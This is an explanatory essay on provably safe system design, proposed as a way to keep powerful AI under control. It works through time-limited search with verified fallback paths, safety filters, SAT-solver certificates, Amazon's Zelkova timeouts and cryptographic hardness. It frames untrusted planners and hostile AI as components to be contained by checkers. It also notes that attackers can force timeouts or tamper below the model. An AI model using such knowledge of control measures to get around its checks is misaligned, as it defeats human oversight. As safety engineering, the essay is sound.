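# Provably safe system design: time-limited search, fallback paths and whether to deploy systems that cannot be verified

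## The proposal and the design pattern behind it

In provably safe system design, engineers prove mathematically, from stated assumptions, that a system cannot do certain harmful things. The approach comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that hardware and software behave as specified. Chip designers have used such proofs routinely since about 2000. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed the same standard for anything that a powerful, hostile AI might attack or misuse, from operating systems to DNA synthesis machines.

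A short and unusually strict version of the proposal comes from a comment thread on the forum LessWrong. In 2024 Andrew Dickson posted an essay there doubting that formal verification would give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, replied at length to him and others that August. One commenter had looked into a proof about an aircraft collision-avoidance system and noticed that much of the real problem lay outside it. The proof covered a simplified model, and the engineers had checked further cases in simulation. The commenter suggested accepting such gaps. Builders could combine proven components with unproven decisions, and an AI could follow a provably safe plan wherever a reliable model fitted the situation and behave cautiously elsewhere. Judgments about which models are reliable and what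 counts as cautious would remain unproven.

Omohundro agreed that this would improve on current practice and that engineers would probably have to work that way for some time. But every unproven part is a potential vulnerability, so he asked whether a system ever needs one. He accepted that some components are too complex to predict. Nobody is likely to prove how long a program will need to solve each instance of a SAT problem (whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true) or to invert a hash function (a procedure that scrambles a message into a short fingerprint). That does no harm as long as the system's correctness and security do not depend on such a prediction. The designer therefore puts a time limit on the search and adds a failsafe path for when time runs out. This gives the software a provable time bound even though the search inside it has none. He concluded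 that anyone who cannot provably bound a system's safety has "no business exposing the public to that system".

The time limit does not by itself guarantee that the system follows the rule about the public, because a program that provably stops after one second can still do something terrible within that second. The failsafe path has to provide the rest of the guarantee. Omohundro gave that path only half a sentence, although most of the difficulty is in designing it.

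### Why proof, and why against AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro had set out the broader position a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or surpasses human experts in all areas) only if every AGI system they deploy carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets requirements written by humans. They wanted the same kind of proof for the physical, digital and social infrastructure around these systems.

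Tegmark and Omohundro assumed AI adversaries because they adopted what security engineers call a security mindset. Ordinary safety engineering guards against wear, weather and honest mistakes, whereas an attacker searches for weaknesses. The AI models of 2023 could already write code, reverse-engineer software and help plan attacks, and the two treated those abilities as a lower bound on what a future attacker would have. They thought careful conduct by the leading laboratories would not remove the problem, because open models circulate freely and anyone can retrain them for hostile ends. Attackers also make rare flaws more dangerous. If one input in a billion makes a controller fail, random use will trigger the failure about once in a billion runs, but an attacker who has found the input can trigger it on every run.

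Proofs are attractive here because no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem from true assumptions, and because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a program of about 300 lines of Python can check any proof written in MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. The 2023 paper therefore allows AI to write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

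Tegmark and Omohundro went further and called their path the only one, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AGI may find it. This is right for a finite machine that someone has described completely, since one could in principle list every reachable state and look for a bad one. The argument is much weaker as practical guidance, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits, and the theorem gives no limit on the length of the shortest proof. An engineer who has searched for a proof and found none has therefore learned rather little about whether the system is safe. The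 argument is defensible as a point about who carries the risk in the meantime, because without a proof the public relies on attackers not finding any flaw the engineer missed.

In his talk, Tegmark proposes a deployment rule similar to Omohundro's. He would outlaw AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures on its side effects. Neither rule requires zero risk. Where probabilities are unavoidable, Omohundro would accept a provable bound on the probability of failure.

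### The terms

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must always or never do. For a driverless warehouse cart that must never cross a painted line because people work on the other side, the specification might be that the front bumper never passes the 50-metre mark. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the assumptions or from earlier steps. A checker is a small trusted program that tests an answer or a proof produced by an untrusted program. A certificate is the data that the untrusted program delivers with its answer so that the checker can confirm it.

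The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the safety proof to hold. For the cart, this includes the checker, the processor it runs on, the brakes, the position sensor and the specification. The specification is included because even a flawless proof about the 50-metre mark protects nobody if the line is at 48 metres. Anything outside the trusted base may be faulty or hostile without affecting the proof. Omohundro also ties each security claim to an adversary class, which is the set of attackers, with stated abilities, against which the claim is supposed to hold. For example, a proof that nobody can steer the cart by radio doesn't cover an attacker who can physically tamper with it.

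Safety in this sense means that certain things never happen. It can conflict with availability, which is whether the system does its job when someone needs it. A cart that stays parked for ever satisfies its safety specification but is never available. Tegmark and Omohundro faced the same conflict with hardware. They would like sensitive devices to erase their cryptographic keys, or even disable themselves, on detecting tampering, but they concede that an attacker could use this to put the devices out of action. The rule against releasing unproven systems also gives up availability for safety, but on a larger scale, since it makes the whole product unavailable.

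A provable bound is a limit on time, error or harm that follows by proof from stated assumptions, and it has to cover the worst case. Suppose a route planner usually answers in ten milliseconds but takes a week on rare layouts. Any bound on its time must be at least a week, even though its average is excellent, and an adversary who can move a few crates will try to create those rare layouts.

The standard objection to proving things about software is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts, making the prediction wrong. A later theorem by Henry Rice extends the result to practically every interesting question about what programs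 compute, so there is no general method for verifying software.

Omohundro replies that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs, because they choose which programs to write and can design them for verification. The simplest example is a time limit. If a wrapper stops any search after T seconds, the combined program provably halts, even if nobody can tell whether the search alone would. Breaking a design into small parts also makes it easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that finding one proof of length 2n means searching about 2^(2n) candidates, while finding two separate proofs of length n means searching only 2^n + 2^n. With n = 20, that is about a trillion candidates compared with two million.

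A checker that accepts only programs it can prove safe will also reject some harmless ones, and their usefulness is lost.

### Search, check, fall back

The cart's route planner is a search, and its builders can treat it as a black box. It may be a SAT solver, a neural network or a program that an enemy has tampered with. Before the search starts, the cart already holds a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it can carry out with no further planning and that ends in a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without violating the specification, such as standing still behind the line with the brakes on. The part of the plan that leads there is the fallback path. Each cycle then runs as follows:

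1. The cart follows its stored plan while the search runs for at most T seconds. A timer then stops the search, whether or not it has found an answer.
2. The checker gets at most c seconds to test the answer. It accepts a new plan only if the plan meets the specification from every state the cart could be in at the moment of handover, and only if the plan brings its own fallback path to a safe state.
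3. If the checker has accepted the new plan by T + c, that plan replaces the stored one. In every other case (no answer, a bad answer, an unfinished check) the cart keeps to the stored plan and, if nothing better arrives, ends up in the safe state.

Safety follows by induction over the cycles. The claim is that at the start of every cycle, the stored plan, followed to its end, never violates the specification. This holds for the first cycle because the engineers verified the initial plan, which can be as simple as staying parked. Suppose it holds at the start of some cycle. The cart follows the stored plan for the next T + c seconds, so it doesn't violate the specification during that time. If the checker has accepted a new plan by then, that plan is safe from the cart's current position onwards, because a sound checker accepts only safe plans. Otherwise, the cart continues with the rest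 of the old plan, which is safe because the whole plan was. Either way, the claim holds at the start of the next cycle, and so it holds for every cycle.

The argument doesn't depend on any fact about the search. It doesn't depend on the checker's speed either, since an unfinished check counts as a rejection. This helps because checking can also take a lot of computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that some methods only look up a value computed in advance, while others solve an optimisation problem at every step. For machines with nonlinear dynamics, that problem is nonconvex, and good worst-case time bounds for nonconvex problems are scarce.

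Control engineers call this type of device a safety filter and have been building them for years. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states the rule. Let x be the present state, u the proposed action and f(x, u) the resulting state. The filter accepts u if f(x, u) lies in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which a backup policy can still keep the system out of failure. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy. For a filter that stores a safe sequence of commands, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives the full induction behind the safety guarantee. The guarantee for all later times holds only if the filter has no need to intervene at time zero, so it does not cover a machine switched on in the middle of an emergency.

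Any stored plan is finite, so its final state has to lie in an invariant set, meaning one that some permitted control can keep the system inside from then on. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), which compares three such methods, also requires a backup policy to bring the system into this set within a fixed time, without leaving the safe region on the way. A cart can easily meet the invariance requirement by staying stationary, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a holding pattern is safe only while the fuel lasts.

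Engineers disagree about how much to verify before the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to monitors that take over from an untrusted controller before the system becomes unsafe, describes two schools. One thoroughly verifies the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. The other assumes nothing about the backup controller. Its systems calculate where the backup controller's commands would lead as they run, and revert to the most recently computed safe trajectory if necessary.

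The published work closest to Omohundro's sketch seems to belong to the second school. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under computer control. Neither its high-performance controller nor its backup controller has been proven safe. The high-performance controller proposes a command, the backup controller extends it into a complete candidate sequence, and a small decision module checks the sequence. If the check does not finish in time, the module aborts it and switches to a backup command. If either controller is faulty or too slow, the module recovers the machine with the safe sequence it stored one step earlier. Once checks finish in time again, the high-performance controller can resume control.

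The robot planner in *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) works in much the same way, but with many candidates at once. It appends a backup to each candidate trajectory, discards those that fail the check and follows whichever remaining one scores best on its planning objective. If none passes, the robot keeps following the last trajectory it committed to.

### What the proof takes for granted

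The induction is short because it assumes the difficult parts as five conditions: someone enforces the cutoff, the checker is sound, the fallback is safe from every state the system can reach within T + c, switching to the fallback does no harm, and the model is right. All five belong to the trusted base, and the result may not hold if any one fails.

The cutoff has to be enforced by a timer that the search cannot interfere with, not just by a stop instruction in the code. If the search shares a processor with the checker and can keep running after its time is up, the deadline has no effect. The search must also be unable to overwrite the stored plan or send commands directly to the motors, because the proof covers only what passes through the checker.

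Soundness means that the checker never accepts a plan that violates the specification. It may reject good plans, but this only makes the cart stop more often than necessary, so designers can keep the checker small and crude. A hostile search can still submit the worst plan that the specification permits, or submit invalid output in every cycle and hold the cart in its safe state indefinitely. The theorem therefore protects the people behind the line but does not guarantee that the cart makes its deliveries.

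The condition on reachable states means that a longer search requires a larger safety margin. If the cart has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop. With T = 0.1 seconds and c = 0.01 seconds, it may travel another 0.22 metres before the brakes come on, so it has to start each cycle at least 1.22 metres from the line. Giving the planner a full second may produce better routes, but it increases the margin to 3.02 metres and leaves the cart less floor to use.

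Switching is easy to overlook because the proof treats it as instantaneous. Real brakes take time to engage, and the sum must include this delay. A hard stop may also tip the load onto the floor. Two controllers that are each stable alone can make a machine unstable if control switches rapidly back and forth between them, so a designer may have to prove something about the sequence of switches as well as each controller.

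That leaves the model, which critics of the whole approach focus on. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that a filter's guarantee "extends only as far as the model, the uncertainty assumptions, and the safe set". The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* argued more harshly that a formal specification and a world model only move the safety problem around, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Even a sympathetic essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, got the bracketed part of its title after a reader pointed out how much the argument assumed.

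Moving the problem helps if it becomes easier to solve, as it clearly does for the cart. Engineers can measure braking distance on a dry floor, but not the behaviour of an arbitrary planner on every possible layout. The gain is much harder to see in the speaker's own example, the harm that a DNA sequence might do in a human body.

The proof does not require an exact model. Omohundro's technique is to work with enclosures, which are ranges guaranteed to contain the true value, and to prove that no range overlaps the unsafe region. For the cart, it is enough to know that the brakes slow it by between 2 and 3 metres per second every second, and to plan for 2. But ranges can widen quickly in a long calculation. He gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest interval method returns a range from −1 to 1. Better methods narrow the range but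 require more computing, and any excess width that remains makes the machine more cautious than it needs to be.

Ranges also fail if an adversary can act below the level that the model describes. Omohundro notes that mechanical engineers know the elastic properties of steel beams very well, but their calculations assume that nobody tampered with the steel during its manufacture. A well-documented example in computing is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Every instruction the program executes is legal in the digital model of the chip, but the flipped bits may belong to another program's cryptographic key or to the stored plan.

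## SAT solving under a time limit

Omohundro's example of a search that nobody can time in advance was a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Engineers use SAT solvers to plan routes, check chip designs and audit security settings by translating each problem into a formula. A solver could also plan the warehouse cart's route, and a tiny planning problem is enough to show how.

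Let a stand for "the cart takes aisle A", b for "the cart takes aisle B", c for "the cart crosses the loading dock" and d for "the dock door is open". The warehouse has four rules:

- a or b (the cart has to take one of the aisles)
- not a, or c (aisle A leads across the dock)
- not c, or d (the cart can cross the dock only if the door is open)
- not a, or not d (carts may not use aisle A while the door is open)

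Each rule is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The formula is true only if all four clauses hold at once.

A modern solver alternates between guessing and deducing. Suppose it first guesses that b is true, which satisfies the rule about taking an aisle and forces nothing else. It then guesses that a is true. Since aisle A leads across the dock, c must be true, and since the cart needs an open door to cross, d must be true. But carts may not use aisle A while the door is open, so d must also be false. Deducing these forced values is called unit propagation, and here it leads to a contradiction.

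The solver now traces the contradiction back through its deductions, which all started from a and didn't depend on the guess about b. It therefore adds a new clause, "not a", and undoes both guesses. With a false, the cart has to take aisle B, and setting c and d to false completes a solution. The learned clause keeps the solver from trying aisle A again. In a large problem, one learned clause can rule out billions of combinations.

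### Why the running time is hard to predict

A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", and a fast method for every SAT problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. But Cook's theorem is about the worst case, and solvers regularly handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. A time limit is hard to choose because the size of a formula is a poor guide to how long it will take to solve.

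In a random 3-SAT formula, every clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly every formula has a solution and solvers find one quickly. When there are many clauses per variable, almost none has a solution, and solvers find contradictions early. The hardest formulas tend to have about 4.27 clauses per variable, where the chance of a solution drops steeply from almost one to almost zero. For 200 variables, that is about 854 clauses.

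Very regular formulas can be just as hard. Take 11 pigeons and 10 holes, and require that every pigeon has a hole and no two pigeons share one. This is obviously impossible, and the formula has only 110 variables and 561 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for formulas of this family, the shortest refutation by resolution grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution is the rule that combines "x or P" with "not x, or Q" to give "P or Q". A basic clause-learning solver reasons in resolution steps, so its running time must grow at least as fast. Solvers that can count or introduce new variables can avoid this exponential growth on pigeonhole formulas, but nobody has found a method that avoids it on all formulas.

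Solving time also varies within a single problem. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c², as with 3, 4 and 5). They split the case n = 7,825 into a million subproblems and picked five at random to compare methods. An ordinary clause-learning solver took 150 seconds on the quickest of the five and 1,373 seconds on the slowest. They first estimated that the whole problem would take 300,000 hours of processor time. After they adjusted some constants in the splitting heuristic by hand, it took about 35,000. A time limit based on the first estimate would have been almost nine times as long as necessary.

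### A 100-millisecond cycle

Suppose the cart's controller runs in cycles of 100 milliseconds (ms) and divides each one as follows.

| Time in the cycle | Task | If the task overruns |
|---|---|---|
| 0–70 ms | The solver searches for a route | A timer stops it |
| 70–80 ms | The checker tests the route | The controller treats the route as rejected |
| 80–100 ms | If there is no accepted route, the controller starts the fallback | The safety proof fails |

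At top speed the cart travels 0.2 metres per cycle and needs another 1 metre to stop, so it must start each cycle at least 1.2 metres from the painted line. The last 20 ms, which allow for the delay in engaging the brakes, account for 4 centimetres of that distance.

By the end of every cycle, the cart either has a route that passed the check or has started its fallback. So under the five conditions of the general proof, the cart never crosses the line, even if the solver receives a pigeonhole formula.

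The cart may still not get anywhere. The controller will discard a good route that the solver would have found after 71 ms. If the solver meets its limit in 99% of cycles, it misses one cycle every ten seconds on average. At 99.999%, it misses one about every 2.8 hours. These averages probably understate the problem because they don't account for how the misses are grouped. The warehouse looks almost the same 100 ms later, so a layout that was too hard in one cycle is likely to be too hard in the next. A stored plan may carry the cart smoothly through one missed cycle, but not through fifty in a row.

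### "Yes", "no" and "unknown"

A solver can answer satisfiable, unsatisfiable, or, if the timer stops it first, unknown. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting the values into the formula. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026), for example, a search divided the numbers from 1 to 207 into five lists so that no list contains two different numbers together with their sum. However long the search took, a reader can confirm the result by checking that every number appears exactly once and then checking 10,609 sums.

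This suits a planner, because a route is a solution and the checker can test it. For many safety questions, however, the system may act only if no solution exists. Suppose the controller must determine whether any positions of the other carts, consistent with the sensor readings, would lead to a collision on the proposed route. A solution is then a set of positions that leads to a collision, so the cart may drive only if the solver returns "unsatisfiable". A faulty or hostile solver could return that answer without searching.

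A solver that runs out of time returns "unknown", which means that it has not found a collision but has not proved that none is possible. The controller therefore has to react as if the solver had found one. A programmer can easily get this wrong by writing "if there is a collision, brake; otherwise, drive", which makes the controller drive after every timeout, even when a collision is possible.

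The solver has to justify an answer of "unsatisfiable" with a certificate. Suppose aisle B has a ramp that must be down for the cart's wheels and up for its load to fit under a beam. If e means "the ramp is down", this adds two clauses, "not b, or e" and "not b, or not e", and the cart has no route left. A certificate for this needs only two lines, which the checker can verify by propagation without guessing. The first is the learned clause "not a". The checker assumes that a is true and propagates until it reaches the same contradiction as before. The second is the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. With "not a" in place, propagation makes b true and then requires the ramp to be both down and up.

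Most solvers write such certificates in a format called DRAT. DRAT also allows the solver to delete clauses it no longer needs and to add certain clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A newer format, LRAT, lists beside each line the earlier clauses the checker should use, so the checker does not have to search for them.

Certificates can be extremely large. Heule and colleagues divided the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two sets, neither of which contains a Pythagorean triple, and a computer can check this division in a second. No such division exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the DRAT proof of this takes up almost 200 terabytes. The team published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes from which others can rebuild the proof. The two formulas look alike on the surface, and after simplification both have about 3.92 clauses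 per variable.

There is a short explanation of why 7,825 fails. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so 7,825 fits in neither group. This explanation doesn't replace the proof, because nobody knows how to show that every valid division separates the pairs this way without a huge case analysis.

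Certificate size matters to a controller because checking takes time too. Heule and colleagues spent about 35,000 hours of processor time on solving and 16,000 on checking. At the same ratio, a refutation that took the cart's solver the full 70 ms would need 32 ms to check, more than three times what the schedule allows. Checking takes even longer if the checker is itself a proven program. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second verification of the same theorem with such a checker, in which solving took 508 processor days and checking took 2,608. These ratios come from one enormous problem and from tools that are now ten years old, so they are a rough guide at best. But they suggest giving a controller with a short cycle problems where finding a solution establishes safety, and leaving problems where safety requires a proof that no solution exists to the design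 stage, when a long check does little harm. In *Schur Number Five* (2017), for example, a formally verified checker spent 36 processor years on a two-petabyte certificate.

A certificate also covers only the formula, so the translation of the real question into clauses has to be trusted. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) treats the correctness of the encoding, the program that implements it and the checker as separate matters, and notes that nobody can formally guarantee the encoding. To reduce the risk of an encoding error, Heule and colleagues kept their encoding program to 19 lines, short enough for a person to check. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) uses a second encoder that rebuilds the clauses from their definitions, and lists what each part of the result depends on, including some checking programs that nobody has formally verified.

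### What Amazon does when the solver runs out of time

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has run a solver with a time limit on a very large scale. AWS customers write policies that state who may read or change their data. A policy can contain many statements that allow or deny access, and their combined effect is easy to misjudge. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that translates policies into formulas for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. SMT extends SAT to conditions on numbers, text and other data.

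One of their examples is a folder of course material. The policy lets everyone read the folder, except that students may not read the exam answers. But "everyone" includes the whole internet, so anyone who isn't a student can read the answers. Zelkova detects such problems by comparing policies. If one policy is supposed to be no more permissive than another, the solver looks for a request that the first allows and the second refuses. AWS uses the same method to decide whether a policy makes data public, by comparing it with a special reference policy. The reassuring result is that no such request exists, as with the cart that searches for collisions.

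The problem is PSPACE-complete in the worst case because policies can contain wildcards that stand for arbitrary text. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably much harder. Real policies are usually much easier. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova could answer 99% of questions in under 160 ms. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), which describes a way to count the internet addresses that a policy admits, reports answers within three seconds for 99.999% of the policies evaluated. But by 2022 Amazon was generating a billion solver queries a day, and if 0.001% of those ran past a time limit, 10,000 queries a day would go unanswered.

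When a query about a storage container times out, Zelkova classifies the container as public, and Amazon's blocking feature then shuts off access to it. This is the correct way to treat "unknown" if the aim is to keep data private, but legitimate users can lose access to their own data even though nobody has changed any settings. Some smart locks also depend on these checks, so a timeout could lock their owners out of their homes. Whether a locked door is safe depends on what the specification is meant to protect.

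The consequences of timeouts have made Amazon cautious about upgrading its solvers. When its engineers tested a new version of one solver against the old one with a 30-second limit, the new version answered some queries that the old one could not, but timed out on others that the old one could answer. In another test, simply reordering a formula's clauses and renaming its variables, which doesn't change its meaning, pushed some queries over the limit. The engineers would not accept an upgrade that locked out even one customer, so they kept the old solver and added the new one beside it. Zelkova now runs several solvers on each query and uses the first answer.

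That reduces timeouts but weakens the safety argument. If Zelkova accepts the first answer without checking a certificate, every solver in the group belongs to the trusted base, because a bug in any of them could cause Zelkova to report public data as private. Amazon's engineers wanted certificates for this reason, and noted in 2022 that SMT solvers were well behind SAT solvers in producing them.

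### Searching before the system runs

A search that runs overnight before a product exists locks nobody out. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter pointed to a 2023 paper in which engineers broke a verification problem into smaller pieces and proved a double-precision division circuit correct in 7.5 hours of computing. The commenter thought this showed how hard it is to verify even one component, and said chip makers still have to rely on simulation for whole chips. Another participant answered that the work has to be done only once, and Omohundro added that a proof is just as valid if it took a long time to find.

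For a divider, the proof is well worth 7.5 hours. Pouarz and Agrawal, in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, note that a division bug in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million. Testing every input would take too long. They estimate that simulating all pairs of 16-bit numbers would take 150 days, and there are about 8 × 10^28 times as many pairs of 64-bit numbers. The proof covers all of these pairs. The search takes place before anyone depends on the chip, which then only has to divide.

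Design-time solvers also run into time limits, but people can then change the problem, which nobody can do for the cart in the middle of a cycle. *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model (Extended Version)* (2016) used a limit of two hours, compared with the cart's 70 ms. Pouarz and Agrawal could not get a proof for a multiplier in reasonable time, so they first proved the case in which all but two bits of one operand are zero. They then freed one bit at a time, using each result to prove the next. This took 99 separate jobs and about four hours. Certora, which sells a program verifier built on SMT solvers, advises its customers on how to prevent timeouts.

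The phrase "one-time cost" is too optimistic for two reasons. First, people do much of the work. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (2019) reports that about a tenth of the operations at the chip designer Centaur still needed human help. For dividers whose running time varies, people had to find suitable invariants, which are facts that remain true from one step to the next. Second, the problem persists. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) describes a "multiplier wall" that automatic solvers still hit on circuits that multiply and add in one operation.

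The other reason is that designs change, and the proof may then need repairs. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (2011) describes a proof for an AMD multiplier that a single machine could check in about 11 hours. Most changes to the circuit required a few days of repairs to the proof, but when the designers added another level of power-saving controls, the repairs took a few months.

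Where possible, it still makes sense to move a search from run time to design time. If the warehouse only ever uses 500 layouts, its engineers can spend a week computing and checking routes for all of them, and the cart can then look up the right route in a table in microseconds. The cart has to stop if a layout is not in the table, so this works best where engineers can predict the inputs, as they can for a divider.

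### Attackers who force timeouts

The safety proof does not prevent an attacker from making every search fail. An attacker who can choose the formula can submit a hard one, such as a pigeonhole problem or one that encodes inverting a hash function. The cart will remain safe but will not make deliveries. Anyone who learns which arrangements of crates make the planner fail can stop the cart remotely when this would most harm the business.

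How much a timeout matters depends on who controls the input. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk for security engineers about Zelkova, raised the question of whether some policies make the tool time out. Even if some do, whoever writes a policy is usually allowed to block access anyway, and gains little by doing it through a timeout. In the warehouse, a visitor who isn't allowed to touch the controls can still change the input by pushing a crate. A service that runs many customers' formulas on shared machines is more exposed, because one customer's hard formulas can use up computing time that the others need. Giving each customer a separate time budget limits the damage.

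Designers can also restrict which formulas the solver accepts. Every clause in the aisle problem contains only two conditions, and an algorithm can solve such formulas in time proportional to their length. If the planner accepts only formulas of this kind, up to a fixed size, and the time limit is long enough for the largest of them, no attacker can force a timeout. However, many real planning problems cannot be expressed in clauses with two conditions. Capping the size alone helps much less, judging by the pigeonhole example, which has only 110 variables.

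### A time limit needs a real clock

Omohundro's remark that a time limit gives software a provable time bound is true of an idealised machine. On a real one, the bound also depends on how long the hardware takes to react. Engineers usually estimate this by running the code many times and recording the longest run, but this only shows that the worst case is at least that long. In worst-case execution time analysis, analysts model the processor, bound the time of every path through the program and take the largest bound, which is an upper limit if the model is right.

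Modern processors make this difficult because they are built to be fast on average. The time to fetch a value from memory depends on what the processor fetched before and on what its other cores are doing. *Formally verified 32- and 64-bit integer division using double-precision floating-point arithmetic* (2022) notes that on several common types of processor the time for an integer division depends on the numbers involved, and that builders of safety-critical control systems prefer predictable designs.

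The objection is serious, but it applies to only part of the system. The solver and the checker need no such analysis, because the controller cuts both off when their time is up. Only the code that handles the timer, makes the decision at 80 ms and starts the fallback has to finish on time, and engineers can keep this code short, free of open-ended loops and on a simple processor of its own.

A separate processor is useful because even a search that isn't designed to interfere with the fallback can slow it down. After 70 ms of solving on a shared processor, the fast memory is full of the solver's data, so the processor has to load the fallback code from slower memory. A test of the fallback on an otherwise idle machine would miss this delay. Some designers prefer to limit a solver by the number of contradictions it may reach, which makes every run repeatable. But the time per contradiction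 varies between formulas, so the cart would still need a clock. Engineers can further reduce their dependence on the computer by fitting brakes that close unless a signal arrives every 100 ms. The cart then stops if the controller hangs, and the proof depends on the brakes and a small timing circuit instead of on the controller responding on time.

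## Cryptography, where safety needs a problem to stay hard

Omohundro applied his time limit and failsafe path to both SAT solving and hash inversion. For hash inversion, they work only if the designer's own system is doing the searching. An attacker searches on his own computers, where the designer's timer has no effect, and people are safe only as long as the attack fails.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, produces a 256-bit digest. Inverting a hash function means finding a preimage, which is any message that has a given digest.

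Suppose a random six-digit PIN unlocks the warehouse cart's maintenance menu, and the cart stores only the PIN's digest. If a technician forgets the PIN, a recovery program hashes possible PINs until a result matches the stored digest. If the program hasn't found the PIN after a minute, the manufacturer can stop it and have the technician reset the cart by hand. Omohundro's remedy fits this case because nobody gets hurt if the search fails.

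A designer can limit an attacker's guesses only while every guess has to go through the designer's device. If a thief has to type his PIN guesses into the cart, the cart can lock itself after ten wrong attempts, which leaves him a chance of ten in a million, however good his computer is. But if he copies the digest, he can search at home, and a graphics card that computes a billion digests a second can try every PIN in a millisecond.

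A designer who replaces the PIN with a random 256-bit key must then argue that the thief's search will take too long. A timer can enforce an upper bound on the running time of the cart's planner, but security against the thief needs a lower bound on the running time of every program he might use, and no device can enforce that.

### How long an inversion would take

Each guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching a given 256-bit digest, so an attacker needs about 1.2 × 10^77 guesses on average. The Bitcoin network, probably the world's largest collection of hashing hardware, reached about 10^21 attempts per second in 2025. At that rate the search would take about 3.7 × 10^48 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

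A large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about (π/4)√N steps. For a 256-bit key, that is 2.7 × 10^38 steps. A quantum computer that evaluated the hash a billion times per second, far beyond any existing machine, would need about 8.5 × 10^21 years. The steps have to run one after another, so sharing the work among a million such computers makes the search only a thousand times faster.

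These figures are reassuring, but they only show how long the known general methods take. They don't rule out a shortcut that nobody has found yet.

### One-way functions and P versus NP

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. Some program computes f(x) in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of x. But if a polynomial-time program is given f(x) for a random x, its probability of finding an input that gives the same output eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows, for every constant c. The input has to be random and long, which is why hashing could not protect the PIN.

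Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle a famous open question, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems, such as SAT, for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.

Suppose P = NP, and an attacker has the digest y of an unknown 256-bit key. He asks whether any key that starts with 0 has the digest y. Anyone could verify a "yes" by hashing such a key, so the question is in NP and he can answer it quickly. He writes down 0 if the answer is yes and 1 otherwise. He finds each remaining bit in the same way, and after 256 questions he has a complete key with digest y. This works for every function that is easy to compute, so if P = NP, there are no one-way functions. A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore prove that P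 differs from NP, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the early 1970s.

Even that proof would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some instances of some problem are hard, and a key is safe only if nearly all random instances are hard. SHA-256 also has a fixed size, so statements about polynomial growth do not apply to it. An engineer would want a proof that every circuit that inverts it needs an enormous number of logic gates. The best general lower bound proven for any problem in NP is a little over three gates per input bit, or fewer than a thousand gates for a 256-bit input.

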